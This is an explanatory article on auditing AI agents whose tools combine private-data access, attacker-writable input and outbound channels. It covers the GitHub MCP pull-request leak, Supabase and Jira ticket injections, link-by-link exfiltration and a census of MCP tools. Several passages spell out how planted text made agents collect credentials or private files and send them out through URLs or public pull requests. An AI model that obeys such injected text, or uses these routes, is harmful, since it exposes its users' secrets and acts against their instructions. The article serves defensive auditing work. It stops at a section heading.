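# Auditing AI agents for the combination of sensitive access, untrusted input and outbound reach

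## What the audit looks for and why it checks three things together

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. Attackers can use an agent to steal data when it can read sensitive data, takes in text that an outsider may have written, and can send information out. In an audit for this combination, a person or program reviews the agent's tools, settings and permissions and reports where all three conditions hold. Many useful tools meet one or two of the conditions, so approving tools one at a time can miss a set of tools that together meet all three.

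### The parts of an agent

A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading a file, fetching a web page or sending an email. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a paper on limiting what agents do, divides an agent into a model, a system prompt that sets its role, a set of tools described in ordinary language, and conventional program code that connects them. The model only produces text. When that text includes a tool's name and arguments, the surrounding code runs the tool and adds the output to the model's next input.

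Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside programs called MCP servers. A server gives the model each tool's name, accepted inputs and description, and the model chooses among tools using only this information because it cannot see the code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19,200 tool descriptions with the code behind them, using a checker built on a language model, which flagged 9.93% of the pairs as inconsistent. In the paper's example, a tool described as only looking up the weather also stores the city and reports the query to an analytics service, which an auditor who read only the description would miss.

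A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. The agent configuration is the files and settings that determine which tools, servers, skills, credentials and permissions the agent has. Some auditors can see more of this than others. *AgentLens* (2026), which covers audits before deployment, assumes the auditor is a trusted insider with access to the source code, prompts, tool definitions and permission settings.

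### Why a model follows text it was only meant to read

Prompt injection is text, placed in content an agent reads, that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker needs no access to the agent; an email to its owner may be enough. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguishes it from jailbreaking in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). In jailbreaking, someone directly persuades a model to give an embarrassing or forbidden answer. He thinks developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss injection as the model vendor's problem.

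Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command. Database programmers solved this by sending commands and values separately. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, warns that language models may have no such fix. A model receives one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and predicts the next token. If a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application, the model receives that instruction in the same sequence as the recruiter's request.

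Developers label which parts of an agent's input came from the user and which came from a tool, but the labels are weak. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how models internally represent the source of a passage and found that style outweighed the label, so text that sounded like a user registered as a user. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) argues more generally that if a system separates commands from data only by looking at the content, an attacker who controls the content can imitate a command. It argues that training can make such attacks less likely to succeed but can't guarantee that none will, though this does not mean every deployment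 will be compromised.

Recent models may be much harder to fool. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that, in a test it commissioned of its Claude Code agent, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its newest models. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a running collection of his notes, Willison welcomed the figure but wanted independent confirmation, and doubted that the defence would stop a malicious software package that project instructions told the agent to run. PromptArmor, a security vendor, claims successes against frontier models from every provider in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of such attacks. Both companies have a commercial interest in their results. Training on more attacks does not always make a model safer. In an experiment covered in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), a small model retrained on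 7,132 successful attacks was easier to hijack than one retrained on 4,282, apparently because the larger set repeated the same few tricks. That experiment used only 40 tasks, all chosen as weak spots.

An auditor checking for the three conditions assumes that hostile text will sometimes work and looks at what the agent could then reach, so the audit does not depend on how the dispute is resolved.

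### The three conditions

Willison published his post on 16 June 2025 and called the combination the "lethal trifecta".

*Sensitive access* means the agent can read private data or credentials, or use the authority a credential gives. Examples include a mailbox, a private code repository, a customer database and an assistant's stored memories of earlier conversations.

*Untrusted input* means that outsiders can write text that may reach the model. The condition holds even if nobody has attacked yet. A single application can contain both trusted and untrusted data. *Agent-Sentry*, for example, classes an email client's contacts and drafts as trusted because the client manages them itself, and received messages and attachments as untrusted because anyone may have sent them.

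*Outbound reach* means the agent can get information to a place where an outsider can see it. Sending email is the obvious case, but Willison also counts any tool that can make a web request, load an image or offer the user a link to click. Replying on a public support ticket is another example.

Data theft of this kind requires sensitive access, untrusted input and outbound reach together. An agent with no private data has nothing to leak, and an attacker can't inject instructions into an agent that reads only its owner's text. Without outbound reach, the agent can't send the data out, although an injected instruction could still make it delete files or corrupt an answer. Willison usually recommends cutting outbound reach, because that reduces the agent's usefulness least. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting released in June 2026 that restricts outgoing network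 requests. OpenAI does not claim that the setting keeps hostile text away from the model.

People disagree about which three properties the phrase "lethal trifecta" covers. TechTarget's *The agentic AI 'lethal trifecta'* reports that analysts pick different trios, and that some include an agent's power to reconfigure other systems or its ability to pursue long-term goals without asking a human again. Bhattarai and Vu replace outbound reach with "external action capability", which includes changing a database or writing to memory. An agent that reads private records and strangers' support tickets, and can alter an internal table no outsider sees, has the trifecta under their definition but not under Willison's. Meta's Rule of Two, a design rule, uses another related trio. Two auditors can therefore both report "no lethal trifecta" after checking for different things.

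### Readable credentials and held authority

Agents often get sensitive access through a credential, and it matters where that credential is stored. Some credentials are plain text that the model can read. Willison's notes describe an attack on Antigravity, Google's coding tool, in which a poisoned web page led the agent to collect cloud-service keys from a settings file. The tool's file viewer would not open the file, so the model printed it with a shell command. A thief can use such a key from anywhere until its owner cancels it.

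In other set-ups a connector holds the credential on the agent's behalf. The model sends a request, the connector attaches the key, and the key never appears in the text. A search for exposed secrets finds nothing, yet the agent can do whatever the key permits. The MCP server of Supabase, a database host, shows the danger. In a scenario that Willison recounts from the security firm General Analysis, a developer asks a coding agent to list the latest support tickets. The connector works under a role that bypasses the database's row-by-row access limits. One ticket, written by an attacker, tells the agent to copy a private table into the ticket thread, where the attacker can read it. (The table contains access tokens, so here held authority gives up readable credentials as well.)

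Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a program with high privileges that acts for someone with low ones. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies. A researcher at Ox Security, a software security firm, made the same point in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, saying that the agent already has the permissions and the attacker only has to persuade it to use them. Moving a key from a file into a connector still helps, because nobody can then copy the key, but the agent keeps its sensitive access until the owner narrows what the key permits.

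### The flagging rule and a worked example

Let S be a set of tools. For any tool t, write A(t) if it gives sensitive access, U(t) if it brings in untrusted input and O(t) if it gives outbound reach. The audit flags S exactly when

∃ a, u, o ∈ S : A(a) ∧ U(u) ∧ O(o)

The audit flags a set of tools if at least one gives sensitive access, at least one brings in untrusted input and at least one gives outbound reach. These may be three different tools or the same one. Removing a tool may clear the flag, but adding one never can.

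Suppose an agent has a web fetcher that accepts any address, a file reader that opens only private files the agent's owner wrote, and a mail sender.

| Tool | Sensitive access | Untrusted input | Outbound reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web fetcher | no | yes | yes |
| File reader | yes | no | no |
| Mail sender | no | no | yes |

The tools fail the rule as a set because every column has a "yes", but a reviewer who checks each tool alone would pass them all because every row has a "no". In an attack, the user asks for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction, and the agent follows it by opening a private file and emailing it out. Each call is ordinary on its own. Invariant Labs, a security company, calls such a sequence a "toxic flow".

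The set still fails if the mail sender is removed, because the file reader supplies sensitive access and the fetcher supplies both untrusted input and outbound reach. A web address can carry data, so the agent can leak a file by requesting a page on the attacker's site with the file's contents written into the address. The attacker's server logs the request, so the attacker gets the data even if no page comes back. A reviewer who thinks of the fetcher only as a tool for bringing text in will miss this.

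Restricting which addresses the agent can open is a better repair, though whether it works depends on the exact rules. Anthropic designed the fetching tool in its Claude chat application to open only exact addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, and links on pages it had already fetched. This blocked addresses assembled from private data, but in July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had exploited the permission to follow links. Paul used a site of nested links, one for each letter, so that the agent spelled out private facts through the links it clicked, and obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

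Now suppose the owner closes every such gap, so that the fetcher only brings in untrusted input, and puts the mail sender back. Each tool now meets one condition, so every pair of tools passes but the three together fail. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a formal version of this: components that cannot reach a forbidden capability separately may reach it together, and a model that records only pairwise links cannot represent the failure. The proof shows that this can happen but doesn't indicate how often.

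Some evidence shows how often attacks depend on combining tools or skills, although none of it isolates the three conditions. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) cites a test of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities needed more than one tool. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) reports experiments with pairs of skills, one that finds a target and one that acts on it. Attacks succeeded at most 1.4% of the time on average with a single skill loaded, and about a third of the time with both.

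### How auditors test, and how to score them

In a static audit, the auditor examines settings, descriptions or code without running the agent. *Agent Audit* (2026) presents a static tool that analyses agent code and MCP configurations before deployment. In a dynamic check, the auditor runs the tool or agent and observes what it does.

Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, tried static and dynamic analysis on nine deliberately vulnerable MCP servers. Their static analyser flagged two. Their dynamic analyser, which fed the servers hostile inputs in a sandbox and recorded the system calls, flagged all nine. The gap is less impressive than it looks, because the seven servers the static analyser missed were in JavaScript, which it could not yet read. The dynamic analyser also gave five of those seven the same risk score, although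 their flaws differed.

Dynamic checks also have a weakness, because their results depend on the model. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, gave three Claude models the same skills and the same request to download and run a file. Haiku 4.5 issued the whole chain of commands in all nine trials, Sonnet 4.6 refused every time, and Opus 4.7 mostly stopped after the download. An agent that passes a dynamic check may therefore fail it after the owner switches models, whereas a static finding about its tool set still holds.

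Two measures describe how well an audit performs. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it flags:

precision = true flags / (true flags + false flags)

recall = true flags / (true flags + missed cases)

Wang and colleagues' scanner shows how low precision can go. From 1,520 public skills they took the 651 that passed individual inspection, formed 211,575 pairs, and flagged 22.25% of the pairs for dangerous combined capabilities. Human review of 200 hits led to an estimate that 18.2% of hits were real risks. All 200 came from flagged pairs, so the exercise says nothing about recall. (The scanner's "lethal trifecta" pattern also leaves out untrusted input, which the researchers treat as a matter of how an attack arrives.)

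Recall alone can make an audit look better than it is, since a scanner that flags everything scores 100%. It should be reported with a second measure, such as precision or the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports 15.9% recall and a 16.3% false-positive rate for Cisco's MCP scanner, run offline with only pattern-matching rules on sessions where an attacker may have tampered with a server. The scanner flagged harmless sessions about as often as tampered ones, so its flags were almost useless for telling them apart. It was checking for tampering rather than the three conditions, but it read tool descriptions, as many audits of the combination do.

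Auditors also need to decide beforehand what counts as a correct flag. If it means that the tool set meets all three conditions, a careful reading of the configuration can confirm it. If it means that an attacker could steal data today, the answer also depends on how well the model resists attacks, so the same tool set may be a true positive one month and a false positive after a model upgrade.

### The unit of audit

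Applying the rule requires choosing a unit of audit, which is the set over which the three conditions are counted. It can be one tool, one server, one session, one agent, one machine or a group of linked agents. Wang and colleagues count over the skills available in a single session and assume that the agent can use all of them freely. Some of the pairs they flag would pose no danger where the software isolates skills from each other.

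Auditing one server at a time catches some cases. Willison notes that Atlassian's MCP server could read private data, take in public issues and post replies, so an audit of that server alone would have flagged it. The fetcher and file reader would pass the same audit because they come from separate servers. Even auditing a whole agent can be too narrow. Suppose one agent reads web pages and writes notes to a shared folder, and another reads those notes along with private files and sends email. If the auditor treats the folder as internal, the first agent lacks sensitive access, the second appears to lack untrusted input, and both pass. Yet content from a web page can still reach the agent that sends email through the notes.

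## The GitHub data leak and Invariant Labs' scanner for tool combinations

GitHub's official MCP server can meet all three conditions on its own. GitHub stores code in repositories, which may be public or private. The server gives an agent sensitive access by letting it read its user's private repositories. It exposes the agent to untrusted input by letting it read issues, the bug reports and requests that anyone can post on a public repository. It provides outbound reach through pull requests, which are proposed code changes that everyone can see when the repository is public. In May 2025, Invariant Labs researchers Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner showed that an attacker could use these functions to publish private data.

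### How one issue exposed private repositories

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the attack. The researchers created an account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories, then connected GitHub's server to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, running Claude 4 Opus. They posted an issue containing a prompt injection on the Pacman repository. In its opening, which Willison quotes in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, they praised the project and regretted that its author was not better known. As a remedy, they asked the reader to go through the README file (the introductory page) of all the author's repositories and add a chapter.

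The researchers, acting as the account's owner, then asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, opened the private repositories and copied what it found into a pull request on the Pacman repository. Anyone could then read about the owner's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the attack needs no software bug, because the server works through the user's own account and so gives the agent access to whatever the user can see. Invariant Labs calls the problem architectural and argues that GitHub cannot solve it by patching the server. It also claims that the attack affects any agent using the server, whatever the model. The tools meet the three conditions under any model, but Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack with only one model and gave no success rate.

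Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call by default. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that developers can avoid the leak by checking each action carefully, but the researchers suspect that many choose "Always Allow" and stop looking. Even an attentive user would have to notice that opening a private repository was unrelated to the request.

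Invariant Labs recommends limiting the agent to the repositories it needs. It also offers a rule, enforced by its Guardrails product, that allows only one repository per session. The rule compares each pair of GitHub calls and raises a violation if the second uses a different repository or owner from the first. In the demonstration, the rule would have stopped the agent when it moved from the Pacman issue to a private repository. It would not stop an agent with a separate file reader from copying a document off the user's disk into a Pacman pull request, because that attack involves only one repository. The rule also blocks legitimate work that spans two repositories. GitHub's server receives the same repository names, so GitHub could in principle enforce a similar limit itself. The claim that no server-side change can help therefore seems too strong.

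### Toxic flow analysis, step by step

Invariant Labs found the GitHub problem with an automated analyser. In June 2025 the software security company Snyk announced that it had bought Invariant Labs. On 29 July Invariant Labs (2025) published the method as "toxic flow analysis", with a preview in its free scanner, mcp-scan.

The scanner first looks for agent configurations where applications such as Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent) and Claude Desktop normally keep them. A configuration lists the agent's MCP servers, with a command to start each server on the same machine and a web address for each remote one. The scanner runs the commands, contacts the addresses and requests the names and descriptions of each server's tools.

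Snyk then uses AI classifiers to label the tools as destructive, sensitive or public, according to Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025). The scanner uses this labelled dataset to assess the tools it finds on a machine.

Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes two main steps in the analysis. First, the software builds a flow graph of the orders in which an agent might call its tools. The graph records how far to trust each tool's output, how sensitive the tool's data is and whether the tool could send data out. The software then searches the graph for harmful sequences and scores them. In the GitHub case, one such sequence runs from the tool that reads issues to the one that reads private files to the one that opens pull requests. Neither company's post gives the scoring formula, so a user can check whether a reported sequence is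 possible but not why it ranks above another.

Invariant Labs calls the method a hybrid because it can also use records of agents at work. These records show which tools an agent has called together, but they can't rule out a sequence the agent has never used, because an injected instruction may trigger it for the first time.

The consultancy Thoughtworks called the method promising but "still in its early stages" in *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), a November entry in its regular guide to new techniques. In April 2026 it kept the same rating, "Assess", while strongly encouraging teams that work with agents to use the method.

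### The definitions of TF001 and TF002

The scanner reports toxic flows under two codes, which Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines. TF001, the "Data Leak Toxic Flow", has three parts:

- An untrusted content tool, whose output an attacker may have written, such as one that fetches a stranger's web page.
- A private data tool, which exposes private data to the agent, for example by reading a file on the user's machine.
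- A public sink tool, which can send information back to the attacker, for example by writing to a public repository or sending a WhatsApp message.

TF002, the "Destructive Toxic Flow", has two parts, an untrusted content tool and a destructive tool. A destructive tool does something irreversible, such as deleting a file or sending money. Under either code, a single tool may fill every role.

TF001 closely matches the rule for flagging the three conditions, but its "private data tool" category is narrower than sensitive access. A tool that uses a powerful credential without returning private text has sensitive access but may not count as a private data tool. If the tool's action is irreversible, it may appear under TF002 instead.

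Cutting off an agent's outbound reach stops it from triggering TF001, but it may still trigger TF002. TF002 is easy to trigger because any coding agent that can read web pages and delete files meets both conditions.

### Whether an auditor must check every combination

Invariant Labs argues that securing an agent means considering every possible combination of its tools, known as the power set, because the agent may use any of them. An agent with n tools has 2ⁿ combinations, or 1,048,576 for 20 tools. Finding out whether a toxic flow exists takes far less work than checking every combination.

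Adding a tool never clears the flag, so if any combination of the agent's tools meets all three conditions, the full set does too. The auditor therefore labels the 20 tools and checks only the full set.

Listing the separate flows takes more work, but not a million checks. Call a flow minimal if it stops working when any one of its tools is removed. Let n_U be the number of tools that bring in untrusted input, n_A the number that give sensitive access and n_O the number that give outbound reach. Every minimal flow comes from choosing one tool for each role, so

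number of minimal flows ≤ n_U × n_A × n_O

If the 20 tools include five that bring in untrusted input, four that give sensitive access and three that give outbound reach, there are at most 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 minimal flows. There may be fewer, because one tool can have two labels. The web fetcher, file reader and mail sender from the earlier example give a product of 1 × 1 × 2 = 2, but only one minimal flow. The fetcher and file reader are enough to leak data, so a flow that adds the mail sender is not minimal. For TF002, the limit is n_U times the number of destructive tools.

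To clear TF001 by removing tools, the owner has to pick one of the three labels and remove every tool that has it. The minimum number of removals is therefore the smallest of the three label counts, which is three in the 20-tool example. Removing one tool from the highest-scoring flow does not clear TF001 if another tool can take its place.

If an agent can call any tool after any other, the flow graph connects every pair of tools, and a harmful path exists whenever all three labels are present. The graph adds information beyond the labels only when it records restrictions that make some paths impossible, such as Invariant Labs' rule of one repository per session.

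The power-set argument is stronger when tools together produce a capability that none has alone. Suppose one tool saves files to a folder and another makes the folder public. Together they can publish a private file, but a classifier that reads each description separately may not label either tool as outbound. An auditor still needs to examine only the full set of tools to learn whether a leak is possible, but can no longer find out by counting labels.

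In practice, a scanner is more likely to go wrong by leaving a tool out. On 1 August 2025, Marina Simakov of the security company Zenity Labs published an attack on Cursor through Jira, a system for tracking work requests. An attacker could submit a ticket, in some companies by emailing the support address. When a developer pointed Cursor at the ticket, the agent read hidden instructions to find "apples", defined as long strings beginning with "eyj". Many login tokens begin that way, so the agent looked for credentials even though the instructions never mentioned secrets. It could then send them out inside a web address.

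Snyk Labs admits that mcp-scan would not have detected this combination. Cursor's built-in tools read the files and made the web request, but the scanner covered only MCP servers that the user had installed. Because its list of tools was incomplete, checking every combination on the list would not have caught the problem. Snyk responded by adding an option to include Cursor's built-in tools.

### From mcp-scan to Snyk Agent Scan

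By 2026 the scanner had become Snyk Agent Scan, which also examines skills. Version 0.4.16 scanned skills only if the user asked, according to Snyk's instructions, but later versions scan them by default.

*Snyk Agent Scan*, a copy of Snyk's project description on the chat application TypingMind, says the scanner covers 14 agents, including Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Codex and Gemini CLI. For OpenClaw, an agent that often has wide permissions, and Amp, a coding agent, the scanner reads skills but not MCP servers. For Gemini CLI, it reads the user's own settings but misses servers set up for a particular project. A server it misses may supply the one condition needed to complete the risky combination, so a clean result for these agents is weak evidence. Snyk's company-wide product added GitHub Copilot in September 2026, according to Snyk's *What's new?* (2026).

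The scanner's 0.5 versions report findings as issue codes, and Snyk plans to retire them. From version 0.6, the scanner gives scored risk indicators instead. TypingMind's copy mentions toxic flows for version 0.5 but not for version 0.6, where its examples include exposure to untrusted or private data and destructive capabilities.

Snyk's *Agent Supply Chain Security*, the documentation for the company-wide product, gives a fuller list. It describes five risk indexes for MCP servers, each scored from 0 to 1,000. Two of them, "dangerous words" and "prompt injection in a tool", concern manipulative text in tool descriptions. The other three correspond to parts of the older codes:

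| What an auditor needs to know | Issue codes | Risk indexes for MCP servers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive access | private data tool, in TF001 | private data |
| Untrusted input | untrusted content tool, in TF001 and TF002 | untrusted content |
| Outbound reach | public sink tool, in TF001 | none listed |
| Irreversible actions | destructive tool, in TF002 | destructive capabilities |
| Whether the parts occur together | TF001 and TF002 | none listed |

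GitHub's server, for instance, would presumably score on private data and on untrusted content, since Snyk's examples of untrusted content include issue trackers. But none of the five indexes is meant to record that the server can also open a public pull request.

By default, the product raises an issue for any index that reaches 600. Each score covers only one server, so someone has to combine the scores of all the servers an agent uses. Snyk warns that the free scanner's output is experimental and may differ from what its business customers see, so a combined indicator could return. Until it does, an auditor using these indexes has to determine outbound reach separately and combine the three conditions manually.

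### A correct warning about a legitimate skill

The issue codes for skills also cover one condition each. W011 flags a skill that reads content from untrusted public sources, which counts as untrusted input. W007 flags a skill that puts credentials such as passwords directly into the model's input, which is one form of sensitive access.

The website skills.sh publishes Snyk's findings on individual skills. *testing-for-sensitive-data-exposure* (skills.sh, 2026) covers a skill that helps an agent look for secrets exposed on a website. On 7 April 2026 Snyk gave the skill a medium-severity W011 warning, with a score of 0.80, because it downloads web pages, the scripts they link to and configuration files, and uses what it finds to decide what to do next.

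The warning is correct, since anyone who can write on the tested site can plant instructions that the agent will read. But the skill also has a legitimate purpose, and it has to read a website to search it for exposed secrets. An auditor who rejected every skill with a W011 warning would ban this kind of testing.

The other two conditions are better places to intervene. The tester can run the skill in a separate environment with no private files or credentials, which removes sensitive access at the start. Any secrets the skill finds may restore that access, so the tester also needs to restrict where the agent can send data. Allowing requests only to the tested site helps, but an attacker who controls that site can still receive data through those requests.

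Other security skills received similar warnings. skills.sh's *source-code-scanning* (2026) lists both W007 and W011 for a skill that searches code for secrets. These cover two of the three conditions, but they are listed as separate findings, with no mention of the combination. In skills.sh's *fix-false-positive* (2026), Snyk applied W011 to a skill that reads public GitHub issues and uses them to edit rules, commit changes and open pull requests. Untrusted text reaches this skill by the same route as in the Pacman demonstration, and the skill can also write to GitHub. The explanation mentions the pull requests, but W011 itself covers only the untrusted input. These cases are too few to show how often W011 is correct, but they show that correct W011 warnings may call for quite different responses.

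### The risk of starting a server to inspect it

The scanner has to start a local MCP server to list its tools, which means running the command in the configuration file. An attacker who wrote that file could have chosen a malicious command, so a developer who downloads a stranger's project and scans it for safety could end up running the attacker's code.

Snyk warns users about this and recommends scanning unfamiliar configurations inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage. The scanner now shows the command and asks for consent before it starts each local server. This helps when the command looks suspicious, but a command may name a program without showing what it does. An unattended scan needs the `--dangerously-run-mcp-servers` option, which skips the consent prompt and starts every server.

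Version 0.6 also prompts the user before contacting a remote server in an interactive scan. It refuses to contact addresses that cloud providers use to hand out machine credentials, because a hostile configuration could otherwise direct the scanner there. The scanner looks up a server's address to check it, and the computer looks it up again to connect. Snyk acknowledges that an attacker who changes the address between the two lookups can get past the check.

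Like some other scanners, Snyk's company-wide product doesn't start local servers. It compares each server with a catalogue of servers that Snyk has already assessed. It marks any server missing from the catalogue "Discovery only" and gives it no risk assessment. A company's own private server seems especially likely to be missing, and it may well be the one with access to the most sensitive data.

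A scan also sends information to Snyk. In version 0.6, this includes details of the agent applications, server configurations, tool names and descriptions, and the contents of skills. The scanner removes secrets from configuration values and text before sending them, and Snyk says it does not store the contents or results of tool calls. Even without secrets, a skill may describe a company's internal procedures, so an organisation has to decide whether it can share that information.

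### Descriptions that are wrong or change later

The labels are only as accurate as the tool descriptions they are based on, and Shi and colleagues found that descriptions do not always match the code. A later census measured how accurately a classifier can label tools from such text. A malicious developer can also choose the wording of a description. The scanner's W001 warning looks for words common in attacks, such as "ignore", "crucial" and "important", but an honest developer may well write "important", and an attacker can describe a data-stealing tool without using any of these words.

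Even accurate tool descriptions can mislead an auditor, because they leave out how the owner has set up the server. One owner may connect GitHub's server with a credential that opens every private repository, while another uses a credential limited to a single public one. The tool descriptions may be identical, although only the first agent has sensitive access through the server. An auditor who relies on them will either flag both agents or pass both, without taking into account that the second owner has already made the fix Invariant Labs recommends.

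A server's developer can also change a tool's description after the user has approved it. In a "rug pull", as security researchers call it, the developer offers a harmless tool and later replaces it with a malicious one. The scanner's W003 warning reports that a description has changed since an earlier scan, so it can't appear on the first scan. The agent may also start using the new version between scans. Snyk's background mode shortens this delay by scanning at regular intervals, but W003 can't detect a change to the tool's code if the description stays the same.

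## A census of 12,230 agent tools

In *Mind Your Server*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label 12,230 tools from 1,360 public MCP servers, then ran the tools to check the labels. They confirmed that 1,062 tools (8.7%), from 370 servers (27.2%), could supply at least one of the three conditions. The paper first appeared in September 2025 as *Parasites in the Toolchain*.

That title refers to what the researchers call a parasitic toolchain attack, a prompt injection that makes an agent misuse legitimate tools, often from several servers. In their example, a social media post contains instructions for any AI assistant that reads it to open mcp.json, a settings file that may contain API keys, and email the contents to the attacker. A scanner that looks for malicious servers would miss this attack because every server works as its developer intended.

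### How the researchers labelled the tools

The researchers took servers from two online directories, PulseMCP and MCP Market, and from the GitHub list Awesome MCP Servers. Because they planned to run the servers, they kept only those that a user can download and start with a single command. Their program, MCP-SEC, started each server and recorded the name, description and accepted inputs of every tool.

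A language model then read these records and gave each tool all of the three labels that applied, if any. An *external ingestion tool* fetches text that an attacker may have written, so it brings in untrusted input. A *privacy access tool* reads sensitive files or personal data, so it gives sensitive access. A *network access tool* can send or publish any text to an outside destination, so it gives outbound reach. The privacy label, like the private data category in TF001, is narrower than sensitive access.

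The model saw all of a server's tools at once, so it could use the other tools as context. Three human reviewers then checked the labels. The researchers measured how far the reviewers agreed using Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of judgements on which the reviewers agreed, and Pₑ is the share expected if they had labelled at random. Their kappa was 0.72, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually consider this substantial agreement, but reviewers can still reasonably disagree about some tools. For instance, a tool that searches a company wiki brings in untrusted input only if outsiders can edit the wiki, which may be unclear from the tool's description.

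Zhao and colleagues report that the labelling had a precision of 85.5%, so about one flag in seven was wrong, and a recall of 98.0%, so it missed about one in fifty of the tools it should have flagged. That balance is sensible for a first screening, because a later test can remove false flags but won't cover tools that the screening missed.

Both figures depend on the reviewers' judgement, which may not have been fully independent of the model's. They worked from the model's summary, reasoning and proposed labels for each tool, with the original description as a reference. The researchers put this work at 71 hours, or 21 seconds per tool. At that pace, reviewers may have accepted plausible explanations too readily.

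### From 5,666 flagged tools to 1,062 confirmed ones

The labelling flagged 5,666 tools, or 46% of the total. The researchers then tested the flagged tools in Cursor, using a program that simulated a keyboard and mouse. For each label on a tool, the program typed a request that named the tool and asked the agent to use it in the way the label described.

A language model read the resulting chat logs, and people checked its verdicts. An ingestion tool passed if the outside content appeared in the conversation. A privacy tool passed if it reached sensitive data, such as a confidential file or another application's message history. A network tool passed if a call to it sent private data in its inputs.

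Only 1,062 of the flagged tools (19%) were confirmed, meaning that they did what their descriptions promised when their own users asked. These runs did not involve an attacker.

The other 4,604 tools are unconfirmed but not necessarily harmless. If the 85.5% precision applies to all the flagged tools, about 820 of the flags were wrong. That would leave some 3,800 unconfirmed tools that probably had the capability, although it was never demonstrated.

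Many of the servers could not be tested fairly. About 30% of the servers needed access tokens for outside services where the researchers could not register, for example because the service required a credit card check or a company login. Others depended on databases, desktop applications or Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many computers. Some servers did not run reliably even when set up correctly.

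These obstacles probably bias the results. A server that requires a company login is likely to hold company data, so the researchers may have been least able to test the tools with the most sensitive access. An auditor inside the company would have the login and could finish the test. That auditor should keep a flagged tool on the list until someone has run it or read its code.

The share of tools in the collection reported as risky can be 46% or 8.7%. The 46% figure includes several hundred probable mistakes, while the 8.7% figure leaves out tools that the researchers could not run. The 8.7% figure is better supported, but it probably underestimates how many tools have these capabilities.

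### Two complete tools and 37.6 million triples

Most of the confirmed tools have only one label:

| Labels on the tool | Number of tools |
|---|---|
| Ingestion only | 472 |
| Privacy only | 391 |
| Network only | 180 |
| Ingestion and privacy | 9 |
| Privacy and network | 4 |
| Ingestion and network | 4 |
| All three | 2 |

Altogether there are 487 ingestion tools, 406 privacy tools and 190 network tools. (The paper also breaks down the 370 servers in this way, but its subtotals add up to 368, so the tool counts are a better guide.)

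The researchers use execute-command, which runs any command the agent gives it, to show how a single tool can meet all three conditions. One command downloads a web page with hidden instructions, another prints a settings file, and a third uploads that file to an attacker's site.

An auditor who checked the tools one at a time would flag two of the 12,230. But an agent with access to all of them would have

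487 × 406 × 190 = 37,567,180

ways to choose one tool for each role. Counting only minimal flows, which contain no redundant tool, gives these totals:

| Tools in the flow | Minimal flows |
|---|---|
| One | 2 |
| Two | 5,160 |
| Three | 33,219,360 |

More than 99.9% of the minimal flows therefore need three separate tools, so an auditor who checked only single tools or pairs would miss them all.

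No real agent has 12,230 tools, so the millions say little about any one person's risk. It is more useful to ask how likely an ordinary collection of tools is to meet all three conditions. Suppose an agent has n tools drawn at random from the census. Let q_U be the share of tools without the ingestion label, q_UA the share with neither the ingestion nor the privacy label, and so on. The chance that the agent has all three labels is

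1 − (q_Uⁿ + q_Aⁿ + q_Oⁿ) + (q_UAⁿ + q_UOⁿ + q_AOⁿ) − q_UAOⁿ

Based on the confirmed tools, this is about 7% for 20 tools, 38% for 50 and 75% for 100. The servers in the census have nine tools each on average, so someone might get 50 tools from five or six servers.

This calculation is only a rough guide. Tools from the same server tend to share labels, which makes a complete set less likely than calculated. But the calculation also leaves out unconfirmed tools and any file reader or web browser built into the agent, which could make a complete set more likely.

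People also choose servers for different jobs, which tends to bring the conditions together. Zhao and colleagues sorted the servers by purpose and found ingestion tools in 28% of social media servers and 24% of information retrieval servers. Privacy tools were most common in servers for software development and testing, at 29%, and network tools in servers for communication and email, at 37%. A programmer may well meet all three conditions with an ordinary setup of one server for searching, one for coding and one for email.

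Confirmed tools also appeared on popular servers. Of the 370 servers with at least one confirmed tool, 82 had 100 or more GitHub stars, which are similar to bookmarks, and several had more than 1,000.

### Ten chains tested in Cursor

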